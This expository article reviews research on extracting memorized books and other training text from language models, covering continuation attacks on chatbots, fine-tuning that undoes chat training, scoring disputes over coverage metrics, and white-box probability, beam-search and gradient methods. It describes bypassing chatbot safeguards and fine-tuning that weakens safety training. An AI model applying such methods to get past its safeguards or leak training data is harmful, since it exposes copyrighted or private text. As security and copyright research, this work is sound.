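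The procedure has two phases. In the first, the researchers take the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, withhold the end of that passage, and ask the chatbot to continue from the rest. The book passes if the reply contains an unbroken run of words that covers at least 60 per cent of the withheld part. The team uses this result only to decide whether to go on to the second phase, and doesn't count it as extraction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the request directly, but the team had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 first.

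In the second phase, they repeatedly ask the chatbot for more without supplying any more text from the book. They stop when the chatbot refuses or writes something that marks the end of a book, or when they reach a limit on the number of requests. Errors on the provider's side also ended some runs. They then join all the replies and compare the result with the real book.

### Scoring a near-copy

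An exact-match rule is too strict for a whole novel, because a single changed comma would break the match. Ahmed and colleagues instead measure near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that appears in long, nearly exact passages. A program calculates it in three steps:

1. It finds runs of words that occur in both texts in the same order, starting with the longest run and then searching on either side of it.
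2. It joins runs that are no more than two words apart and discards any result shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining passages if they are no more than ten words apart, and discards any result shorter than 100 words.

In both rounds of joining, the gap must also be about the same length in the two texts. The score is then

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining passages ÷ words in the book

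If a chatbot copies 60 words, changes two, and copies another 70, the program joins the two runs and counts 130 words, excluding the two it changed. If the chatbot copies 60 words and then produces new text, the program counts none of the 60.

This standard is demanding because a hundred words of English prose come to about 130 or 140 tokens, well over twice the usual minimum for extraction. The score also excludes passages that the chatbot writes out of order and counts a repeated passage only once.

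As a control, the team tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. The first phase failed on every system. This is limited evidence that the text extracted from other books came from training data, because the first phase also failed on every system for *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen books from Books3. One unseen novel is also a much smaller comparison than the thousands of unseen passages that Cooper and colleagues used with OLMo 2. The length of the matches is stronger evidence, because no one would expect a model to write thousands of words of a particular novel by chance after seeing only its opening.

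### Results for the books

All four systems reproduced part of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| System | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Requests for more text | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

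An appendix to the paper gives slightly lower scores of 92.3, 74.0, 69.0 and 3.9 per cent. The longest string anyone had extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 was a little over 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words. Gemini's longest passage was more than ten times that length, but only nearly exact.

Claude also reproduced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, though not as clean copies. The output for *The Great Gatsby*, for example, scored 97.5 per cent but repeated some parts of the book at length.

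Most books yielded far less. According to the figures in the appendix, 34 of the 45 runs that reached the second phase scored 10 per cent or less, and eight of the other eleven were Claude's. Memorized passages covered 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, but none of the four production systems reproduced even 1 per cent of the book.

These systems may have memorized less of the book than Llama did, but the two tests also differed. The Llama test supplied 50 tokens of the real text before every passage it checked. In the chatbot experiment, each new request built on what the chatbot had already written, so once it departed from the book, later requests didn't supply the real text to bring it back. Ahmed and colleagues found that a typical run reproduced at least part of the first chapter before it strayed.

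A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*, but that came to about 3,700 words. All four systems also wrote thousands of words that borrowed a book's characters, plot and themes without copying its sentences. The score excludes this material, although it may matter in a copyright case.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that chatbots fine-tuned by its researchers could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book, but this figure measures something different from the similar-looking percentage in the study by Ahmed and colleagues. Cooper explains that the *Whack-a-Mole* score counts every match of five or more words, pooled from 100 replies for each excerpt. Together, the replies contain about 100 times as much text as the book, and each prompt includes a detailed summary of the excerpt. Ahmed and colleagues score a single continuous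 output and count only passages of at least 100 words. Cooper co-wrote that study and so has a stake in the comparison, but the difference in method is clear from the definitions.

### Why GPT-4.1's low score is hard to interpret

GPT-4.1 stopped because it refused to continue. In the Harry Potter run, it reproduced text from the first chapter, wrote that the chapter had ended, and then refused the next request. All the text that the main experiments extracted from GPT-4.1 came from first chapters, so the 4 per cent score is weak evidence of how much of the rest of the book the model had memorized.

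The team tested this with a more intensive procedure that restarted at each chapter and supplied the chapter's first sentence. It recovered more text, so GPT-4.1 had memorized more than the main experiment showed. But the procedure also gave the model more of the real book, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In an early trial on ChatGPT's website, the team extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not do reliably through the API. The published scores may therefore understate what ordinary users could obtain.

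### No ranking of the four systems

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the Harry Potter scores to rank the systems. They adjusted the settings separately for each system to extract as much text as they could, and they mostly report the single run that produced the most. They also bypassed the safeguards on two of the systems but did not try this on Gemini and Grok, where it might have changed the results.

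The team tried nine combinations of settings on every book with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that recall could vary widely. The combination that worked best for Harry Potter, which they used for all the main Gemini results, was not always the best for other books. A fair ranking of the systems would require many more books and a common set of conditions. The results show that each system had memorized the text it reproduced, but not that Claude memorizes more than the others or that GPT-4.1 is the hardest to attack.

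### What extraction cost

Claude's high costs in the table came largely from the amount of input. For the Harry Potter run, the team paid for about 29 million input tokens to obtain 118,000 output tokens, a ratio of nearly 250 to 1. Each new request included the conversation so far, which grew with the extracted text. Most of the Claude runs cost more than $100.

The $2.44 figure for Gemini covers only the successful run. Ahmed and colleagues spent $171.26 on all their second-phase Gemini runs for that book, including those used to find good settings. An attacker who already knew the settings would pay $2.44, but having to find them might bring the total closer to $171.26.

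Even the cheap runs are an impractical way to get a novel, and the researchers repeat an earlier remark that there are easier ways to pirate a book. But $120 is a small expense for a publisher who wants evidence that a model has memorized its books.

### Disclosure without a quick fix

Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series in its chat interface, but the researchers don't attribute this to the disclosure. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

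The repeated-word attack was easier to block because few people have an ordinary reason to send a prompt that repeats one word hundreds of times. Requests to continue a story are much more common, so a provider can't refuse them all. Some providers check the output instead. In early trials, Google's service sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to information about its safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In the final experiments, though, the team often made hundreds of requests in a row without being blocked.

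### Different attackers, different knowledge

Both attacks require only black-box access, but they suit different attackers. The untargeted attack by Nasr and colleagues did not require the attacker to already know any of the training text, and it could reveal material the attacker had never seen, including strangers' contact details.

The book extraction targets a work the attacker chooses. The attacker must already have the work's opening, which is easy to get for a published novel. The attack can recover long, continuous passages in the right order, whereas the repeated-word attack produced scattered fragments. The output is also easier to check, since the researcher can compare it with one book instead of searching nine terabytes of web text.

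A novelist can therefore use the 2026 method to test whether a chatbot has memorized a particular book. The method is of little use to someone who wants to know what private documents a model has memorized but has nothing to start from. It also works best on text that the model has learned very thoroughly, and the training data is likely to contain many copies of famous novels and quotations from them. The results don't show how easily the method would recover an obscure document that appeared in the data only once.

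### What developers report about their own models

Developers can test memorization more directly than outsiders because they have the training set. Google does this regularly. For *Gemini 2.5*, it tested more than 700,000 training documents for discoverable memorization, using prefixes and continuations of 50 tokens each. It counted a continuation as approximately memorized if it differed from the original by no more than 10 per cent.

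The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models memorized long text at a much lower rate than Google's earlier large models. Google also checked the memorized outputs with a tool that detects possible personal information and found none. The tool is designed to flag too much rather than too little, so it probably didn't miss many obvious cases. But testing random documents produces few memorized outputs from models like these, and Google concludes only that the rate of personal information was too low to detect. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives the same result for Google's smaller downloadable models.

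Approximate copies now make up most of the memorized text in these tests. They were 1.5 times as common as exact copies in Gemma, 14 times in Gemini 1.5 and about 24 times in Gemma 3. Counting only exact matches would miss nearly all the memorized text in Gemma 3. Part of the apparent decline in exact copying could reflect a shift to slightly altered copies, but *Gemini 2.5* reports that approximate memorization has also fallen.

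Low rates don't rule out memorization. In a similar test on about a million samples, *VaultGemma* found detectable memorization in every Gemma model except the one Google trained with a formal privacy guarantee.

Google's low average for Gemini 2.5 and the 76.8 per cent recall of a Harry Potter novel can both be correct, because the average covers documents drawn from across the training data. A single novel hardly affects it and may not be in the sample at all, even if the model has memorized almost every page. Someone who owns the rights to a famous book would therefore learn little from the average about how much of that book the model has memorized.

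The version of the model a developer tests can also affect the measured memorization rate, because chat training can hide memorized text, as it did in GPT-3.5. The memorization section of *Gemini 2.5* doesn't specify whether Google tested base models or finished chatbots. If Google tested chatbots, chat training could account for part of the low rate.

Other companies have published less evidence of this kind. Most of the earlier audits that *Gemini 2.5* cites come from Google, and the main exception is Meta's report on Llama 3. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, the book study gives results for a few famous works but no average across the training data.

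Google's report dates from July 2025, and Ahmed and colleagues finished their main experiments that September, so neither covers models released in 2026. Google's figures had been falling from one generation to the next, which is some reason to expect lower averages in its newer models. There is no comparable series for OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Even a falling average would not show whether a newer chatbot can still reproduce a famous novel.

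## Extraction by fine-tuning a closed model

The attacks on chatbots described so far required a prompt that got around the model's chat training. Some companies let customers train the model further. OpenAI opened a fine-tuning service for gpt-3.5-turbo in August 2023, and Nasr and colleagues used it to make ChatGPT complete text again. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* later reported that fine-tuned chatbots could reproduce most of a novel from plot summaries, a result that Cooper disputes.

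### Changing the weights without seeing them

A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model's weights without seeing them. For example, a bank that wants a chatbot to write letters in the bank's style can upload sample letters for the model to be trained on. This gives the bank more access than a chat window, where prompts can't change the weights, but less than it would have if it could download them.

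The customer can also change the model's alignment, because further training can alter the weights that make it behave like an assistant. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* cites a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten harmful examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training. Even harmless examples could weaken the safety training, so a customer can weaken it by accident.

Cooper points out that a fine-tuned copy is no longer the model the public uses, so text extracted from it doesn't show what an ordinary user might come across. The text still shows what the original weights contained, as long as it wasn't in the customer's own fine-tuning examples. Researchers have to rule that out before they count anything as extracted.

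### Making ChatGPT complete text again

Nasr and colleagues wanted to reverse the chat training directly instead of searching for a prompt that disrupted it. They fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on examples of text completion so that the models would again continue whatever text they received. One set of examples came from documents in The Pile, and the other from text that the repeated-word attack had already extracted from ChatGPT.

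They then gave each model 1,000 random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, the same test that had extracted almost nothing from the original chatbots. The table shows the share of the output that was memorized.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | After fine-tuning on memorized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% |

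After fine-tuning on memorized text, gpt-3.5-turbo reproduced at least one memorized passage in 24 per cent of its replies, and GPT-4 did so in 20 per cent. The share of memorized text in gpt-3.5-turbo's output was almost six times as high as under the repeated-word attack, which had failed on GPT-4. The fine-tuning experiments cost $3 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $30 for GPT-4.

The paper gives the improvement for gpt-3.5-turbo as 210-fold in one place and more than 900-fold in another. The first figure is relative to the 0.08 per cent in the table. The second is apparently relative to the 0.02 per cent from the team's earlier, much larger test, which is a more reliable baseline.

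Almost none of the extracted text repeated the fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning on memorized text, gpt-3.5-turbo produced no 50-token string from those examples. GPT-4 produced 94, out of more than 195,000 different strings, and those 94 were meaningless lists of two-letter combinations.

Most replies began with new text and started copying later, after an average of 71 tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo and 104 for GPT-4. The memorized passages had a median length of about 500 characters. The longest was 2,610 characters, about the most the reply limit allowed, so some passages might have continued without it. Only three replies from gpt-3.5-turbo and two from GPT-4 contained telephone numbers or email addresses.

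Fine-tuning on memorized text probably did more than undo the chat training, because the instruct model scored only 2.48 per cent on the same test. The examples may also have taught gpt-3.5-turbo to favour the kinds of web text it had memorized. For this extra effect, an attacker must already have some text the model has memorized, but examples from The Pile, which is public, were enough to raise the rate about fifty-fold.

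### Choosing which document to extract

Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo to complete text, which let them target a particular document by prompting the model with its opening. The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT had given no such control over what the model revealed. The fine-tuned model completed over three-quarters of the passages it was known to have memorized.

They also tried text that OpenAI might have used for training, without knowing whether it had. Given excerpts from published books, gpt-3.5-turbo reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in about 4 per cent of cases and the next 75 in 2.5 per cent. GPT-4 reproduced the next 50 in about 6 per cent. The prompts averaged 315 tokens, so the attacker must already have a good part of the text. The rates are averages over all the excerpts, some of which may not have been in the training data. If only half were, gpt-3.5-turbo's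 50-token rate for that half would be about 8 per cent.

The team then tested a fine-tuned GPT-4 on the articles in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Given the title and first 400 characters, the model could continue many of the articles word for word. It did less well on randomly chosen *Times* articles from the same period. The newspaper had a reason to select articles that ChatGPT reproduced well, so the random articles are more representative of its archive. A 2024 blog post by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, two members of the team, also describes the experiment. Cooper, another member, reproduces the post's graph of the results to illustrate that a continuation counts as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens long.

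The paper gives no results for articles from the fine-tuned versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, because a filter cut off their replies after a few tokens. The filter didn't cover fine-tuned GPT-4, from which the researchers extracted *Times* articles. However, OpenAI had given them special access to fine-tune GPT-4, so ordinary customers could not have repeated this extraction at the time. The attack on gpt-3.5-turbo used only the public service.

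### What chat training hides

Fine-tuning can also help show whether chat training erases memorized text or only makes the model less likely to output it. Nasr and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 by comparing the base model, the chat model, and the chat model after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions in the table had trained on memorized text from ChatGPT.

| Model size | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after fine-tuning |
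|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 13B | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.95% |
| 70B | 4.11% | 0.0% | 1.44% |

Chat training reduced the share of memorized text in the output to zero, and fine-tuning raised it to between a third and two-thirds of the base model's rate. At least some of the memorized text had therefore survived chat training. It's unclear from this experiment whether chat training erased some of the rest or whether a better attack could recover it, as the researchers suspect. The fine-tuning examples may also have suited Llama poorly, because they came from text that a different model had memorized. Fine-tuning on ordinary documents recovered much less, 0.12 per cent for the 70B model.

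An auditor therefore shouldn't treat the fine-tuned model's extraction rate as a measure of all the training data memorized in the weights. In Llama 2 70B, the fine-tuning attack would have missed about two-thirds of the leakage found by testing the base model.

### From plot summaries to book text

The fine-tuned models in these experiments still needed the opening words of a document. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, first released in March 2026, tests whether a description of the content is enough. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose in a given author's style. A company that sells writing software might train a model for the same task.

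The team tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, none of which were among the fine-tuning examples. It divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt in about half as many words. Each fine-tuned model then wrote 100 versions of every excerpt from its summary.

For 30 of the books, the models had trained on other works by the same author. For the other 51, they had trained only on novels by Haruki Murakami and had to reproduce books by 32 other writers. The main measure is coverage. A program looks for every run of at least five words that a reply shares with the book, ignores runs that also occur in the summary, and combines the matches from all the replies:

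coverage = words of the book that fall inside at least one match ÷ words in the book

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4 per cent, and its longest verbatim passage was 26 words long. After fine-tuning, average coverage across the three models was 35 per cent for books by the same author and 49 per cent for the books by other writers. The highest coverage was 85 to 90 per cent, and the longest passage in a single reply was more than 460 words long.

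The choice of author for the fine-tuning examples made little difference. Five randomly chosen pairs of authors gave results close to those for Murakami, as did Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels. Computer-generated stories had much less effect. The team concluded that training on real books, rather than practice at expanding summaries, reactivates text the model memorized in its original training.

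### Why coverage overstates memorization

Cooper published a critique of the paper in September 2026, after people involved in current or possible copyright lawsuits asked about using it as evidence. Cooper accepts that the longest passages are genuine extraction but objects to the coverage scores, which count much shorter matches.

A five-word match is much shorter than the usual 50 tokens, and many five-word phrases could occur in any novel. The program also counts contractions such as "don't" as two words, so some matches contain fewer than five ordinary words. If a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, one reply that contains it covers all six occurrences.

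Pooling 100 replies per excerpt also makes chance matches more likely, because a phrase counts if it appears in any one of them. Some of the paper's results for GPT-4o show that the score can be a poor guide to longer passages.

| Book | Coverage before fine-tuning | Coverage after fine-tuning | Longest passage in one reply, in words | Passages over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Never Let Me Go* | 8.4% | 60.8% | 225 | 117 |
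| *Purple Hibiscus* | 6.7% | 45.4% | 94 | 43 |
| *Conversations with Friends* | 12.4% | 45.1% | 21 | 1 |
| *The Corrections* | 5.5% | 26.3% | 20 | 0 |

*Purple Hibiscus* and *Conversations with Friends* have almost the same coverage, but the model produced 43 passages of more than 20 words from one book and only one from the other. According to Cooper, 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model have coverage of 20 to 51 per cent but no passage of more than 20 words.

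Cooper also complained that the paper didn't report how long the matches were. A breakdown in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* suggests that most were short. In the test on other authors' books, 76.6 per cent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in runs of 50 or more. Since coverage averaged 49 per cent, the long runs made up roughly 3 per cent of a typical book.

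The models had memorized a few books much more thoroughly than the average indicates. Long runs from GPT-4o covered 68.9 per cent of the text of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, which is good evidence that GPT-4o can reproduce most of the book. But a similar coverage score for another book might consist almost entirely of short phrases.

### Text that the summary may supply

A summary names the characters, describes the events in order and may repeat some of the author's words. The program discards a match only where five consecutive words also appear in the summary, so a model can assemble a longer match from words that appear separately in the summary.

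Cooper illustrates this with an invented book that contains the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". The summary says that a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh. A model that has never seen the book could easily write the original sentence, but the program would count all eight words as memorized because no five of them appear together in the summary.

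The risk is greatest for GPT-4o. The team's published code prompts it to use every sentence of the summary in order, an instruction Cooper couldn't find in the paper. The code for Gemini and DeepSeek doesn't appear to include this instruction, which makes the three models' scores harder to compare.

The experiment with computer-generated stories can't show how much the summaries contribute, because it changed the fine-tuning examples but tested books that the models had probably seen in training. Fine-tuning on real novels might also make a model better at turning a summary into literary prose, which would increase the number of matches even for a book it had never seen.

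Coverage was also well above zero in this experiment. For *The Handmaid's Tale*, it was 19.4 per cent for GPT-4o, 20.3 per cent for DeepSeek and 28.2 per cent for Gemini, although the paper describes the result as near-zero extraction. Judged by passage length, that description fits GPT-4o, whose longest passage was 18 words, the same as before fine-tuning. It doesn't fit DeepSeek or Gemini, which produced passages of 90 and 64 words.

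### Do the new controls answer the criticism?

A later version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* adds two checks. One estimates how much coverage arises by chance. The team compared each of the 30 books from the same-author experiment with the text that the fine-tuned models had written for three unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1 per cent. When the team used the unrelated books themselves instead, it was 0.9 per cent. Much of the difference probably arises because the models wrote far more text than those books contain.

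The chance level of 11.1 per cent is well below the averages of 35 and 49 per cent, so coincidence between unrelated texts can't account for most of the coverage. But it is higher than the 7.4 per cent that GPT-4o scored before fine-tuning when given summaries of the right books. Fine-tuned models probably write more like published novelists and so share more ordinary phrases with any novel. If so, some of the increase after fine-tuning comes from a change in style, and the paper's reported rise in coverage, by a factor of 2.5 to more than 15, overstates how much memorized text fine-tuning released.

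This check also leaves out the effect of the summaries. The models wrote the comparison text from summaries of other books, and those summaries couldn't supply the names, events or phrases of the book being scored. The actual false-positive level is therefore probably higher than 11.1 per cent.

The other check tested whether summaries that more closely resembled the original excerpt went with longer verbatim matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the team found almost no relationship, with every correlation within 0.09 of zero. This is good evidence that the summaries didn't produce the long passages. However, the test used only the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper had already accepted that long passages were genuine. The objection concerned the short matches that make up most of the coverage.

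To answer it, the team would need to run the matched comparison that Cooper asked for, applying the whole procedure, including summaries and fine-tuning, to books published after the models' training ended. Neither of the new checks does this, so nobody can yet say how much of a score such as 49 per cent represents memorized text.

### The cost of a scattered copy

Another objection in the critique is that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* didn't report what its experiments cost. Cooper estimates that those on GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, nearly all of it for generating text and only about $300 for fine-tuning. The estimate assumes roughly two million replies, but the number of excerpts in the later version implies about 2.4 million, so it may be a little low.

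The $11,500 cost for 81 books works out to about $140 per book, for fragments mixed with a much larger amount of other text. Someone who wanted to read the book would need a copy to identify the fragments and put them in order, and someone else would have needed a copy to write the summaries. The paper suggests that the outputs "could well substitute for the source works", but its experiments don't support this. Ahmed and colleagues have much better evidence for that claim, since they obtained nearly complete books in the right order without fine-tuning.

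A publisher that only wants evidence of memorization could spend less by generating fewer versions and looking only for long passages, though it would probably find fewer of them.

### What the long passages establish

Even without the coverage scores, the paper shows that fine-tuning on one set of books can make a model reproduce long passages from others. In one example, after training on Joan Didion's other books, DeepSeek wrote more than 400 words of her *Slouching Towards Bethlehem* almost without a break. A summary half the length of an excerpt could not supply that wording.

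Models also often reproduced a different part of the book from the one they had been asked to write. This was true of 39.9 per cent of GPT-4o's verbatim passages of more than 20 words, 21.1 per cent of Gemini's and 14.3 per cent of DeepSeek's. Summaries of 23 parts of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* led to text from the same excerpt. These passages are particularly hard to explain as leakage, because the summary in the prompt described another part of the book.

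Fine-tuning on one author's books can also make a model reproduce long passages by other authors. Murakami's novels don't contain hundreds of consecutive words by another novelist, so a model fine-tuned only on them must have learned those words before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Woolf gave similar results, so a customer could obtain copyrighted text after uploading only public-domain books. Checking the uploaded examples for copyrighted material wouldn't prevent this.

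The paper is less convincing about where the text of the books came from. The researchers searched two large collections of web pages for the longest passages from each book. They found no exact copy of about 90 per cent of the passages longer than 150 words, and took this as evidence that developers had trained on complete books. But when the search ignored capitalisation and punctuation, only 13 per cent were missing. Most of the long passages were therefore on the web in some form. Nearly all the books also appear in pirated collections, so the text could have come from either source.

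The claim that models from different companies memorize the same parts of the same books is plausible but depends partly on the coverage scores. The three models' scores for individual books agree closely, with correlations of at least 0.90. Shared training data would produce this agreement, but all three models also received the same summaries, so phrases easy to guess from a summary would tend to appear in all their outputs.

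The team's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B is further evidence that alignment hides memorized text. The base model reached coverage of up to 92 per cent, including one stretch of 2,680 words. In the instruction-tuned version, coverage fell to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, close to the chance level for some books. After further fine-tuning, it rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. Two French novels showed the same pattern.

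The exact percentages have the same weaknesses as the others, but the direction of the changes matches the Llama 2 results, which counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. Meta publishes the weights of both its base and aligned models, so anyone extracting text from Llama can use the base model, which has no alignment to undo.

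## What access to the weights adds

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can calculate the exact probability the model assigns to any passage, choose how to turn probabilities into text, and compute gradients. Some of these abilities let an attacker recover more text, while others mainly help measure more accurately what the model has memorized.

### Exact probabilities

With the weights, an attacker can find out how likely a continuation is in a single pass, without repeated queries. The program feeds the model the true text and records, at each position, the probability the model gives to the true next token. For a prefix c followed by the tokens x₁ to xₖ, the probability of producing the whole continuation in one attempt is

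p = Pr(x₁ | c) × Pr(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × Pr(xₖ | c, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

The chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see the continuation at least once with probability q, an attacker therefore needs

n = ln(1 − q) ÷ ln(1 − p)

attempts. Suppose the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9. Then p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and an attacker who samples needs about 446 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of seeing the passage. Greedy decoding would return it at once, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most probable one.

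Greedy decoding can also miss text that sampling finds easily. In an example from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Pythia 12B correctly produced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation. It ranked the true 37th token second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and never returned to the original text. With sampling, each sample had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the full continuation. An auditor who relied on greedy decoding would have recorded no extraction. An attacker looking for a credit card number could tolerate several failed attempts, because there are other ways to check whether a number is real.

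The formula also works for diffusion language models, which don't have to generate text from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) multiplies together the probability of recovering each token at the step where the model fills it in.

A grey-box service could supply exact probabilities without giving access to the weights if it returned the probability of every token in a text the customer chose, and not only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position.

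### Mapping memorization in whole books

Cooper and colleagues used exact probabilities in their study of 200 books. They calculated the probability of the second 50 tokens in a 100-token window given the first 50, then moved the window forward ten characters and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 such windows. They counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent. The table shows how much of two books the model could reproduce at stricter thresholds.

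| Model | Book | Probability of 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
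| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The developers of all three models trained them on Books3, which contains both *1984* and *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized practically all of *1984*, but its extraction rate for random passages from Books3 was about 0.6 per cent. None of the models had memorized much of *Sandman Slim*, which is by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. Cooper and colleagues argue that this variation makes class actions a poor fit for claims about memorization, because each author's book needs its own test.

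The team also tested four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the 0.1 per cent threshold. Another control used Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including a passage from the King James Bible and a quotation from a speech by Barack Obama. A high probability is therefore good evidence that a model has memorized some words, but it doesn't show that the developer used the book they appear in.

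This procedure would be a poor way to pirate a book, because the attacker must already have the book to supply the 50 tokens that precede each passage. Some passages would also take about 1,000 attempts, and the output would not show which attempt was correct.

### Choosing how the model decodes

Someone with the weights can replace greedy decoding or sampling with beam search, which follows several continuations at once. At each step it extends all of them, then keeps those with the highest total probability. Beam search can recover a passage like the one from Pythia, where the true text included the second most probable token at one step but was more probable as a whole than the greedy output.

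Cooper and colleagues used beam search to extract *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B. They supplied the first six tokens of the opening chapter and then fed the model only its own output, 50 tokens at a time. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their program deleted the end marker and inserted the next chapter number. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Beam search is deterministic, so the same settings produce the same book again. The team calls this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

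A model may also reproduce a passage with small changes, and a calculation for the exact text doesn't count these near-copies. Adding up all their probabilities is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token passage. Estimating the total by sampling is slow, because a reliable estimate of a 0.1 per cent probability takes about 100,000 samples.

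In March 2026, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues published a method that takes less computation, in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. It estimates the total probability of near-verbatim copies with roughly the computation needed to generate 20 samples. The program follows 20 partial continuations, considers the 40 most probable next tokens for each, and ends with up to 800 candidates. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates that differ from the true text by no more than five token edits. The sum is a lower bound because the search may have dropped other near-copies.

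The search misses little of importance because a likely continuation mostly follows the model's first choices. Any other token has a probability of at most one half, so ten of them would bring the probability of the passage to at most 1/1,024, which is below 0.1 per cent. A 50-token continuation that reaches 0.1 per cent can therefore contain at most nine such tokens.

The team applied the method to OLMo 2 32B, using passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data.

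| Method | Exact copies | Copies with up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates for Wikipedia text written after the training period stayed near zero. The second row includes passages that a user might see only once in 1,000 attempts, so it measures a weaker form of exposure than the first row does.

Larger models had many more passages that could be extracted only as near-copies. For *The Great Gatsby*, there were 76 such passages in Llama 2 7B and 1,606 in Llama 2 70B. Of the 1,606, 1,289 could not be reproduced exactly, because sampling was limited to the 40 most probable tokens at each step and at least one token of the original passage was not among them. A near-copy could differ from the original by as little as a space after a dash.

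### What gradients reveal

In 2024 Wang and colleagues used gradients to improve membership inference. Training has already adjusted the weights to fit the training passages, and the size of a passage's gradient is a good clue to whether the model has seen it. A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so the team recorded only its size in each layer, which came to 1,170 numbers for a model with 6.9 billion weights. They trained a classifier on 10,000 passages from The Pile's training set and 10,000 that the developers had held back.

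On Pythia 1B, the classifier identified 22 per cent of the training passages while wrongly flagging 0.5 per cent of the unseen ones. A test based only on the model's error identified 0.25 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The classifier needs some known training data, but about 1,000 examples were enough for good results. SAFR AI Lab's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, a summary by the same researchers, proposes that a court could audit a model using gradients and a small random sample of training and unseen text, without demanding the whole training set. If the developer chose the sample, the court would have to trust that it was representative.

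A grey-box version of the attack reconstructs the model's final layer from token probabilities, then computes gradients for that layer alone. The original paper reports that it does worse than the white-box attack, especially at low false-positive rates, although the summary describes the two as comparable at those rates. One grey-box version recognized only about 1 per cent of Pythia 1B's training passages at a 0.5 per cent false-positive rate.

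Wang and colleagues also tried to extract text from models they had fine-tuned on 1,000 passages, about 660 pages. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage, generated 20 continuations and chose the one whose error had fallen most relative to the base model. For Llama 7B, this choice matched the true next 50 tokens in 0.6 per cent of cases after one pass through the data, 9.8 per cent after two, 60.2 per cent after three and 90.2 per cent after four.

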